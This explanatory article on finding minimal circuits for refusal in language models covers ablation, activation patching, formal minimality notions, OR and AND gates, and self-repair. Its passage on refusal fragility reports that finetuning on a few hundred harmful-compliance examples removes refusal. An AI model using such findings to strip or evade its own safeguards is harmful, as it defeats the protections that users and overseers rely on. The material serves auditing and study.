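# Minimal circuits for refusal in language models: what counts as minimal, and how to test whether one exists

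## What is a circuit, and what happens inside a model when it refuses?

Refusal is the behaviour in which a language model declines to do what a user asks. For example, a chat model will list the steps for assembling a table, but if asked how to assemble a bomb, it apologises and gives no steps. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains such behaviour by the computations inside the model. It usually does this by identifying a circuit, which is a subset of the model's internal parts, with the connections between them, that researchers claim is responsible for one behaviour. A minimal circuit for refusal would be responsible for refusal and contain no unnecessary parts. Some researchers report very small refusal circuits, but the significance of these reports depends on what counts as a part and on what a model is doing when it refuses.

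### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a layer may have eight of them or several dozen. The MLP, a block of thousands of simple units called neurons, processes the vector at each position separately.

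Neither kind overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ on a prompt $x$ is

$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0(x)$ is the set of starting vectors, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are what the heads and the MLP of layer $k$ add. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which for any fixed prompt mostly just reweights the terms.) After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for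 the next one.

In the bomb prompt, the vector at the position of "bomb" initially represents little more than the word itself. Attention heads at later positions combine it with "how" and "assemble", and by the end of the prompt the residual stream has to contain something that makes an apology more likely than "First, gather", which it doesn't in the table prompt. Since the two prompts differ by one word, some of what the model adds to the residual stream must differ too. Researchers looking for a refusal circuit are trying to find which of these additions matter for refusal.

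Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a head in layer 3 can affect layer 20 as well as layer 4. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, explain how this yields a computation graph with one node for each component and an edge from each component to every later one that its output can influence. Every edge points forward, so the graph has no loops.

Researchers choose what counts as a node, and that choice determines how fine-grained the circuit is. The small open models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if the nodes are heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are individual MLP neurons. A circuit's size therefore means little without the total number of nodes. The claim that ten heads produce the refusal of the bomb request, for example, differs greatly in strength from the claim that ten neurons do.

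### Circuits and the experiments behind them

The word "circuit" first meant a graph of features, which are human-interpretable properties encoded in a model's internal activity. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recounts how later work extended the term to connections between the components themselves. Both uses survive, and in both a circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph, and everything outside it is the complement. A hypothetical refusal circuit might consist of a dozen attention heads that carry the information "this is about a bomb" to the end of the prompt, plus a few MLP layers that turn it into a refusal. Its complement would be the rest of the model, including whatever supplies English grammar and the chemistry of explosives.

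The textbook example of a circuit is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has already occurred once. When a model has seen "Mr Dursley" and reaches "Mr D" again, it needs to produce "urs". One attention head, the previous-token head, marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so the first "urs" is marked as following "D". A second head, the induction head, attends to the token marked as following "D" and raises the probability of that token. In a two-layer model made only of attention heads, these two kinds of head are enough to produce this behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

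Refusal is a harder target because it can take many forms, whereas "urs" is the one right continuation, and because the condition for refusing is a judgement about meaning. Researchers can trace a circuit for a single prompt or for a whole class of prompts, and the components that explain why a model refused the bomb request may have nothing to do with its refusal to write a phishing email. Claims about "the" refusal circuit are usually about the whole class.

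Researchers can test whether a component belongs in a circuit by ablating it and observing what changes. Ablation replaces the component's output with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many prompts. For refusal, one would ablate a head during the bomb request and check whether the model still apologizes. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the replacement value can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

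Activation patching uses a more pointed replacement. The researcher first prepares a contrast pair, two inputs that differ in the behaviour under study and as little as possible in anything else, such as the bomb and the table prompt. The researcher then runs the model on one and substitutes, for a chosen component, the output (the activation) that this component had on the other. If $S$ is the set of patched components, $f$ the model and $M$ a numerical measure of its output, the effect is

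$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

with $\tilde h_S$ the activations taken from the other run. For refusal, $M$ might be the logit of a refusing first word minus the logit of a complying one. Suppose it is 5 on the bomb prompt and falls to 2 once a certain head has its activation from the table prompt (the numbers are invented). Then $s_S = 3$, and that head accounts for a good part of the model's lean towards refusing.

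Patching the bomb activation into the table run instead tests whether the head can make the model refuse a harmless request. A head can pass this second test and fail the first, because other parts of the model may produce the refusal without it. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. This is a rule of thumb for circuits in general and may not hold for refusal.

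### Refusal as a behaviour

Language models are trained in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents rather than helping users. Finetuning on example conversations and human preferences then turns it into an assistant. Most refusal behavior comes from this second phase, in which developers train the model to comply with harmless requests and decline harmful ones, usually with certain fixed phrases.

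Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests even before chat fine-tuning, and readers of the LessWrong post *base llms refuse too* proposed reasons. A prompt that casts the base model as a polite assistant makes refusal a natural continuation, since assistants in ordinary text sometimes turn down instructions. Pretraining data may also contain examples of assistant behavior. Qwen2's, for instance, includes text that an earlier Qwen model generated.

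*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail what pretraining and finetuning each contribute. The team studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, by training a more interpretable replacement for its MLP layers, made of features instead of neurons. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, responded mostly to ordinary pretraining-style text. These fed into a second group of features that responded to many kinds of harmful request, typically in a conversation between a human and an assistant. The team found very few refusal features when it trained its feature dictionaries on pretraining text alone. They hypothesize that the model learns many separate categories of harm in pretraining, and that finetuning combines them into a general mechanism that triggers refusal.

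Refusals open with stock phrases so regularly that researchers use the phrases to detect them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), an answer counts as a refusal if it contains one of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and a separate classifier judges whether the answer contains harmful content. Both scores are necessary because a model can apologize and then comply, or decline without using any of the listed phrases. Claude's refusals very often begin with "I", so Lindsey and colleagues traced that one token back through the model as a proxy for the initial decision to refuse.

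The first-token proxy misses what comes later in a response. When asked the plain bomb question, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, named the kinds of information it would not give, and then recommended a counsellor to anyone struggling with thoughts of violence. When asked a disguised version, it began to comply but broke off at the start of its second sentence with "However, I cannot provide detailed instructions". A circuit for the first token would not cover that later refusal.

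### Recognising, deciding, wording

To refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones, a model has to detect harm, shift its output towards declining, and generate the text of the refusal. A single mechanism could in principle do all three, but the evidence suggests that these functions are at least partly separate in the models researchers have examined.

Recognition can take several steps. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons, which combined with "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activated features for requests about dangerous weapons, which combined with features that mark a human–assistant dialogue to activate a cluster for harmful requests and refusals. That cluster promoted "I" as the first word of the reply. A request to advertise a mixture of bleach and ammonia also requires an inference,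 because each substance is harmless enough to advertise but the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The team studied a stand-in model rather than Claude itself, and they judged that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The best evidence that recognising harm differs from deciding to refuse comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied three open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Chat software wraps each instruction in a few fixed template tokens, so the residual stream can be examined at both the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. The paper did this for harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused, such as "how to kill the lights in my room". These mistakes mostly grouped with other prompts of the same true harmfulness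 at the end of the instruction, but with other prompts that got the same response at the end of the whole prompt.

Grouping is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues added a causal test. At each position they computed the difference between two average activations, which gave them one direction for harm and one for refusal. They then appended a question to a harmless instruction, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Adding the harm direction to the residual stream pushed the answers from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The harm direction changed the model's assessment of the request, whereas the refusal direction only favoured refusal words such as "No", even though "No" here meant that the request was harmless.

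Refusal also seems to depend on much less information than the model has. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a linear classifier used the activations at the last prompt token to distinguish ten categories of harm, with an average AUROC of 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It already reached 0.903 at the first layer. These results don't show that refusal uses the information. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) swapped progressively larger portions of the open model OLMo's representation of moral content between runs. The effect on the model's moral judgements kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off after the first dimension, the one for harm.

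Wording is the hardest of the three to identify. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They found a direction for harm in the middle layers. The change in the residual stream that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to this direction at every layer and was largest near the output. Adding the harm direction in a single pass made a refusing token more likely for a few layers, but the effect faded before the output. Adding it at every generated token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously accepted, against 4% of benign ones. So in this model a refusal builds up during generation. This may well be specific to models that reason in text first, and Kompella and Mahajan did not test a second one.

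*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that ablating one group of features at a late layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B changed refusals from the first person ("I cannot provide instructions") to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. Features in this group affect whether the model refuses at all, as well as how it words the refusal, so the two functions are still not clearly separate.

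"The refusal circuit" can therefore mean the part that detects harm, the part that turns detection into declining, or the part that writes the apology. The experiment often determines which one a researcher finds, sometimes unintentionally. Patching between the bomb and the table prompt picks up all three, because those prompts differ in harmfulness, the decision and the words that follow. Comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it accepted leaves out most of the harm detection.

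### Why the size of the circuit matters

The claim at issue is that a small part of the model produces refusal. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports that 699 of 260,956 candidate edges (0.27%) are enough to rebuild an internal refusal signal after the researchers had removed it, which is a narrower result than producing refusal from the prompt. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that a structure in the model can be used to steer refusal without being the only one that represents it.

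A small and complete circuit would make a model much easier to audit. Behavioural tests cover only the prompts that someone thought to try. An auditor who knew the mechanism could look for inputs that fail to trigger it, and could tell apart failures that look the same from outside. For example, Sarvam-30B, like many models, refuses less reliably in languages other than English. Kompella and Mahajan found that its harm directions in English and the Indian languages were closely aligned in the middle layers (a cosine of about 0.9, where 1 is identical). The failure lay later in the computation, so extra training in recognising harm in, say, Tamil would have been aimed at the wrong place. An incomplete circuit can mislead an auditor, who may find nothing wrong with it and not know about the components that were left out.

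The other reason is that refusal may be fragile. If it depends on a small mechanism that can be separated from the rest of the model, a modest change could remove it and leave the model's abilities intact. Zhao and colleagues saw something close to this when they finetuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness hardly changed, so the finetuning had affected something other than their recognition of harm.

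A small refusal circuit does not necessarily mean that safety training is fragile. Suppose either of two heads is enough on its own to make a model refuse the bomb request. The smallest circuit that produces the refusal then has one head, but ablating that head would not stop the refusal, because the other head is also enough to produce it.

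## When does a circuit count as minimal?

"Minimal" has a definite meaning only once a researcher has specified what the circuit must reproduce, how closely, on which prompts, what values replace the rest of the model, and what units measure the circuit's size. A circuit with no unnecessary parts can still be incomplete. For example, if a model has two interchangeable refusal heads, a circuit with just one of them has no unnecessary parts, yet it leaves out the other head.

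### What minimality is relative to

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, express these choices as a faithfulness condition $\Phi(C, G)$. This is a yes-or-no test of whether a circuit $C$ matches the full computation graph $G$. One version of it is

$$\| f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z},$$

where $f_G(z)$ is the full model's output on input $z$, and $f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha)$ is the output when the circuit runs normally and the complement $\overline{C}$ has the fixed values $\alpha$. The circuit passes if the two outputs differ by at most the tolerance $\delta$ on every input in the set $\mathcal{Z}$. The researcher chooses each of these, and each choice can change which circuit is smallest.

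The output $f$ could be the logits for the first word of the reply or a judgement on the whole answer. The judgement would also cover refusals that begin later, like Claude's reply to the disguised bomb question.

*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) shows the effect of the tolerance. The paper describes a search for the smallest set of parameters that predicts the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings gave predictions that correlated at 0.959 with those of a true bigram model. The best subnetwork reached 0.987, and the correlation levelled off only at around ten million parameters. A researcher who accepts a correlation of 0.95 will therefore report a much smaller subnetwork than one who requires 0.98.

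A larger set of inputs usually makes the minimal circuit larger. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows a related effect for the parts of an image that a fixed digit classifier needs. With the image divided into sixteen blocks, eleven are enough to preserve every prediction on 510 test images, but fifteen are necessary if the blocks can take any combination of values. Hadad and colleagues found something similar for circuits in a network that reads handwritten digits. Circuits checked for faithfulness on sampled images averaged 12.6 neurons, but only 19.2% of them stayed within the tolerance for all small changes to those images. Circuits checked with a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs, averaged 15.8 neurons, and all of them passed. A refusal circuit that is faithful on a hundred plainly worded requests could also need more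 components once the set includes disguised ones.

The replacement values $\alpha$ matter too. For a classifier of small colour photographs, Hadad and colleagues found circuits of about 65 filters (the units of an image network) whether they replaced the complement with zeros or with average activations. When they let the complement take any values it could produce on nearby images, only 46% of the circuits from zero ablation and 33% of those from mean ablation were still faithful. Circuits that the verifier had checked against all these values were similar in size, at about 66 filters, so the circuits that failed contained the wrong filters rather than too few.

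A circuit's measured size depends on how fine-grained the nodes in $G$ are. Chang and Bergen's subnetworks contain under 0.2% of Pythia 1B's parameters. Most of these are in the first MLP layer, but about 18% are in attention layers, scattered over the heads of each layer. If we counted heads and MLP blocks instead of parameters, the same subnetworks would probably include a large part of the model.

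### Four notions of minimality

Once the faithfulness condition is fixed, a circuit can still be minimal in weaker or stronger senses. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four, from weakest to strongest:

- A *quasi-minimal* circuit is faithful and has at least one element whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- A *locally minimal* circuit is faithful, and removing any single element makes it unfaithful.
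- A *subset-minimal* circuit is faithful and has no smaller faithful circuit inside it, so removing several elements at once doesn't work either.
- A *cardinally minimal* circuit is faithful, and no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer elements.

They illustrate the notions with a toy network. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six nodes:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

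The symbol $\oplus$ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its arguments are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its nodes equals $x_2$ for all four possible inputs.

The node $v_1$ does this alone, so $\{v_1\}$ is cardinally minimal. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ also works, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. Neither of its nodes is enough alone, so the circuit is subset-minimal, though it is twice the size of $\{v_1\}$.

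The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ is only locally minimal. Removing $v_1$ makes its output always 0, and removing just one of $v_2$ and $v_3$ makes it $x_1 \oplus x_2$, but removing both $v_2$ and $v_3$ leaves $v_1$, which is faithful.

Hadad and colleagues give $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but by their definitions it is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five nodes changes the output. The full six-node network is a clearer example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, because $v_6$ is always 0 and can be removed.

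The network is small enough to check all 64 subsets of its nodes, of which 16 are faithful.

| Notion | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | $\{v_1, \dots, v_6\}$ | 16 |
| Locally minimal | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | $\{v_1\}$ | 1 |

Every faithful circuit in this network is quasi-minimal, so that notion rules out nothing here.

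### Removing one component at a time

The usual way to find a small circuit is greedy removal. The researcher starts with the whole model and goes through its components in a fixed order, often from the output backwards, ablating each one and checking whether what remains is still faithful. If it is, the component stays ablated. Otherwise, the researcher restores it. One pass over $n$ components takes $n$ checks.

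A single pass can miss components that become removable later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's refusal score on the bomb prompt is 5 and the tolerance is 1. Head P adds 1.5 to the score and head Q subtracts 1. Removing P lowers the score to 3.5, which is outside the tolerance, so P goes back in. Removing Q raises the score to 6, which is just within the tolerance, so Q stays out. Removing P would now bring the score to 4.5, which is also within the tolerance, but a single pass doesn't test P again.

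Repeating the pass until it removes nothing more guarantees a locally minimal circuit. In the worst case, each pass removes only one component, so the process takes $n + (n-1) + \dots + 1$ checks, or about $n^2/2$.

Guaranteeing quasi-minimality takes much less computation. The researcher puts the components in order and removes the first half. If the rest is still faithful, the researcher next tries removing the first three quarters, and if not, only the first quarter, and so on. For $n$ components, this binary search takes about $\log_2 n$ checks to find a circuit that is faithful but stops being so when the next component is removed.

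The largest model that Li and Subramani studied has 1,188 heads and MLP blocks. Each check means running the model on the whole set of prompts. The binary search takes 11 checks, a single pass takes 1,188, and repeated passes take up to 706,266. Trying every subset to find the smallest circuit would take $2^{1188}$ checks, a number with 358 digits. If the units were the model's 350,208 neurons instead, repeated passes could take about 61 billion checks.

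Even repeated passes can end far from the smallest circuit. In the XOR network, greedy removal takes out $v_6$ and then stops at five nodes, whatever the order, although one node is enough. This happens because nodes cancel each other out, and Hadad and colleagues show that it can happen in infinitely many networks. One of their examples computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first two terms cancel, but removing any one of the three changes the result, so greedy removal keeps them all. In a chat model, a head that pushes towards refusal and another that pushes equally hard against it would both stay in the circuit, although together they have no net effect.

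### Monotonicity and blocking sets

With cancellation, adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. For example, $\{v_1\}$ is faithful and $\{v_1, v_2\}$ isn't. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness condition monotonic if this never happens, and they prove that under such a condition a single greedy pass ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

Suppose the pass ended with a circuit $C$ that contained a smaller faithful circuit $C'$. Take a component that is in $C$ but not in $C'$. When the pass tried removing that component, the remaining circuit still contained all of $C'$, so it was faithful by monotonicity, and the pass would have removed the component. But the component is still in $C$, so $C'$ cannot exist.

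Ablation with a single replacement value does not guarantee monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds under a stricter condition, in which the circuit stays faithful for every set of values that the components outside it could take, over a range of inputs at least as wide as the one under test. Adding a component to the circuit then fixes that component at its true value, and the smaller circuit was already faithful for that value. The proof also assumes that any mixture of possible values is itself possible. This is a strong assumption for a transformer, where the output of a head in layer 20 depends on the outputs of the heads in layer 3.

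Monotonicity also connects circuits to blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. Suppose heads A and B can each trigger refusal, and an MLP layer M turns the signal from either one into an apology. Then $\{M\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ are both blocking sets. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest groups that do, $\{M, A\}$ and $\{M, B\}$, are the cardinally minimal circuits. Conversely, the smallest group that shares a member with every faithful circuit is $\{M\}$, the smallest blocking set.

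The algorithm of Hadad and colleagues speeds up the search for the smallest circuit. It tests small groups of components, collects the ones that block, and uses a solver to find the smallest set that contains at least one member of each. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set, and if the set is itself faithful, it is cardinally minimal. On image classifiers, with groups of up to three components, some of the greedy circuits matched this lower bound exactly.

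The search would take a lot of computation for a chat model with 1,188 components, which form about 279 million groups of three. Each check would also require a verifier, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that transformers are still a major challenge for verifiers.

### How hard the exact problem is

A better algorithm might need less computation, but there are mathematical reasons to doubt that one exists for every network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the difficulty of finding circuits grows with network size. Hadad and colleagues cite them, among others, for the conclusion that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable, meaning that no known method can compute them in a reasonable time for large networks. Quasi-minimality and its binary search also come from Adolfi and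 colleagues, and this approach shows how much one has to give up to get a guarantee with little computation.

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied which input features are enough to fix a network's prediction on a given input, whatever values the other features take. For an MLP, even checking one proposed set of features is coNP-complete. Roughly, one counterexample is enough to show that a set fails, but showing that it works means ruling out exponentially many. Finding the smallest such set is harder still, because there are also exponentially many sets to check. Their results concern inputs rather than internal components, but a search for the smallest circuit also involves many candidates, each of which takes a lot of computation to check.

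In neuroscience, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) proved that finding the smallest set of neurons that can sustain a behaviour is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The proof relies on the circuits being that hard to simulate. A transformer's computation graph has no loops and is easy to run once, so this result doesn't carry over to language models.

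These are all worst-case results, and trained models may be easier than the worst case. In practice, researchers avoid most of the difficulty by checking faithfulness on a sample of prompts. Each check then takes little compute, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness on prompts outside the sample.

### When either head is enough, and when both are necessary

Even an exact search for the smallest circuit could miss components that matter for refusal. Suppose again that heads A and B each detect the bomb request, and that a later layer turns their signals into a refusal. The heads form an OR gate if either signal is enough to produce the refusal, and an AND gate if both are needed. The table lists what a researcher would see in each case.

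| Experiment | OR: either head is enough | AND: both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A only | Refuses | Complies |
| Ablate B only | Refuses | Complies |
| Ablate both | Complies | Complies |
| Patch A's bomb activation into the table run | Refuses | Complies |
| Circuit from greedy removal | A or B, depending on the order | A and B |
| Smallest circuit that reproduces refusal | One head | Both heads |
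| Smallest set whose ablation stops refusal | Both heads | One head |

In the OR case, a researcher who ablates one head at a time, restoring each before trying the next, will conclude that neither matters. Greedy removal does slightly better, because it finds one of the two heads. If it removes A first, the refusal survives, so A stays out. Removing B then stops the refusal, so B goes back in, leaving a circuit of B alone. Starting with B gives a circuit of A alone. Both circuits are cardinally minimal, but each leaves out half of the mechanism.

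In Chang and Bergen's terms, a redundant circuit like A alone is sufficient but not necessary for refusal, while with the AND gate, A is necessary but not sufficient.

Minimality conflicts with completeness, which requires a circuit to contain every component that contributes to the behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse this conflict in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* for circuits made of AND, OR and ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate, each component contributes a separate amount to a total. They judge faithfulness by how well the circuit works when everything else is ablated, and completeness by how badly the model does when the circuit is ablated. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness and the smallest with the best completeness both contain every ADDER edge. The first also contains every AND edge and one edge from each OR gate, while the second contains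 every OR edge and one edge from each AND gate.

In their example, an AND gate and an OR gate, each with two inputs, feed into an ADDER gate, for a total of six edges. Five edges are enough for either perfect faithfulness or perfect completeness, but the edge that can be left out differs between the two, so a circuit with both properties needs all six.

### Gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues first tested this in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, built so that they knew the right answer. In the AND version, the output is 1 only if both heads are intact. In the OR version, it is 1 if at least one is. In the ADDER version, one head adds 1 to the output and the other adds 1.5, so the output is 2.5 when both are intact.

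They then ran three methods for finding circuits. ACDC removes edges greedily. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each edge while all the others stay intact. EdgePruning learns which edges to keep, with a penalty on their number. All three found both heads of the AND and ADDER gates. For the OR gate, ACDC and EdgePruning each found only one head, and which one they found depended on the search order or the starting values. EAP found neither, because removing one head changes nothing while the other still works.

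Reversing the direction of patching reversed these results. The methods normally start from a run that shows the behaviour and patch in activations from a run that doesn't, which researchers call noising. Denoising patches activations from the run that shows the behaviour into the run that doesn't, such as bomb activations into the table run. With denoising, all three methods found both heads of the OR and ADDER gates, but at most one head of the AND gate.

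Chen and colleagues propose running both noising and denoising and comparing the resulting circuits. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate.

They applied this to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on three simple tasks. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". On this task they checked the labels by removing one or two edges from the same gate, 30 times for each receiving component. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one edge did almost nothing. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one.

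The circuits from noising alone were also less stable than those from the combined approach. For each method, Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits from different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. On the Mary and John task with 5,000-edge circuits, pairs of EdgePruning circuits disagreed on about 510 more edges, on average, with noising alone than with the combined approach. The gap was 127 edges for ACDC and 14.5 for EAP. With 100-edge circuits, the gap was 8.4 edges for EdgePruning, 3.4 for ACDC and 0.6 for EAP. This fits their explanation that the methods pick arbitrarily among OR edges, and that EAP varies little because it misses them altogether.

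Ablating the combined circuits damaged the model more than ablating the noising circuits did, so the combined circuits were more complete. The two kinds were about equally faithful, so a researcher who tested only faithfulness would see no reason to prefer the combined circuits.

None of the three tasks involves refusal, so a refusal circuit could have a different mix of gates. The gate labels also depend on cutting the noising and denoising circuits to the same number of edges, which Chen and colleagues adopted as a working assumption. When one circuit is much larger than the other, many ADDER edges get the wrong label.

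One of their observations about GPT-2 small might still apply to refusal circuits. Edges into an OR gate almost always came from heads that do the same job, while edges into an AND gate usually came from heads with different jobs. The part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that combines features for dangerous requests with features for a human–assistant dialogue looks like an AND gate because its inputs have different jobs, but we would have to ablate each group separately to confirm this.

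### Self-repair

In an OR gate, both heads are always active, but a model can also have a backup that becomes active only when another component fails. Researchers use the term self-repair when later components change their output after an ablation and make up for some or all of what was lost. For example, a late head might add a refusal signal only when the prompt is harmful and no earlier head has added one.

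Chen and colleagues treat backup heads as OR gates. This works well for heads that are active at the same time, but a dormant backup behaves differently in some experiments. Suppose head A normally triggers the refusal, and head D does so only if A's signal is missing. Ablating A in the bomb run leaves the refusal in place because D takes over, as in an OR gate. But patching D's bomb activation into the table run has no effect, because D was inactive in the bomb run too. Denoising would find A but miss D, so even the combined approach would leave D out.

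Greedy removal can return a circuit that is faithful and as small as possible, but whose only head does nothing when the model runs normally. If it tests A first, D takes over and the model still refuses, so A stays out. Removing D then stops the refusal, so the final circuit contains only D. If greedy removal tests D first, it returns A, the head that normally produces the refusal.

Self-repair also makes components look less important than they are. If a head contributes 3 to the refusal score and a backup component restores 2 when the head is ablated, the score falls by only 1. A researcher who ranks heads by the effect of ablating them one at a time would rank this head too low, and would discard it if the cut-off was 2.

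### Several minimal circuits at once

The OR gate has two smallest circuits, and larger models could have far more. If refusal required any 5 of 10 interchangeable heads, there would be 252 smallest circuits, and if it required any 10 of 20, there would be 184,756. Bassan and colleagues proved a similar result for input features: in the worst case, the number of minimal sets of features that explain a network's prediction on one input grows in proportion to $2^n/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features.

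They also proved that there is only one minimal set if the same features have to explain the prediction on every possible input. Testing a refusal circuit on enough prompts won't necessarily single out one circuit in the same way. The XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits, even though its faithfulness condition already covers every possible input. Testing on more inputs can show which input features matter, but it can't distinguish between two internal routes that always give the same answer.

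More prompts help when the ambiguity comes from the prompts themselves. Simas gives the example of a controller with two hazard sensors. If the sensors always agree in the situations tested, either one is enough, so there are two minimal sets. If the test also includes situations where they disagree, both sensors may be necessary.

Suppose every harmful prompt in a refusal test set has both a violent verb and a dangerous object, and the harmless prompts have neither. A circuit that responds only to the verb and one that responds only to the object would both be faithful. Adding the prompt "how to kill the lights in my room" would rule out the verb circuit if the model answers it.

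Researchers usually find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do, so the circuit they happen to find shapes their explanation. In the verb-and-object example, one team could conclude that the model refuses violent verbs and another that it refuses dangerous objects, even if both used the same prompts and faithfulness condition.

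## Which tests should a candidate circuit pass?

When several circuits are faithful, researchers can't tell from faithfulness alone which one the model uses, so they also test for completeness and minimality. Later work has built on the versions of these tests used in a study of one sentence pattern in GPT-2 small.

### Three criteria for the Mary and John circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" in the Mary and John task, where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. In their account, one group of heads detects that "John" is a repeat, another group, acting at the end of the sentence, steers attention away from "John", and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name into the output. These and some minor groups form a circuit of 26 attention heads. The circuit is 1.1% of the model when counted in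 heads at particular token positions, but 18% when counted in whole heads, of which GPT-2 small has 144. The MLP layers stayed intact throughout, so neither figure includes them.

The score $m$ is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. The full model $M$ scored 3.56. To score the circuit $C$, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside it by replacing its activations with their average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name repeats but preserves the grammar.

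They measured faithfulness by the gap $|m(M) - m(C)|$. It was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the full model's score.

A complete circuit should also keep matching the model when a researcher ablates the same parts in both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$. Take the model with two refusal heads, A and B, either of which is enough, and a candidate circuit that contains only A. With $K = \{A\}$, the circuit has nothing left and can't refuse, while the model still refuses because of B. The gap is large, so the candidate is incomplete.

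A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a small sample. Ten random subsets and each functional group of heads gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. Wang and colleagues then tested ten subsets from a greedy search that chose heads one by one to widen the gap, and found gaps of up to 3.09, most of the full model's score. These subsets usually mixed heads from several groups, and they did not explain them.

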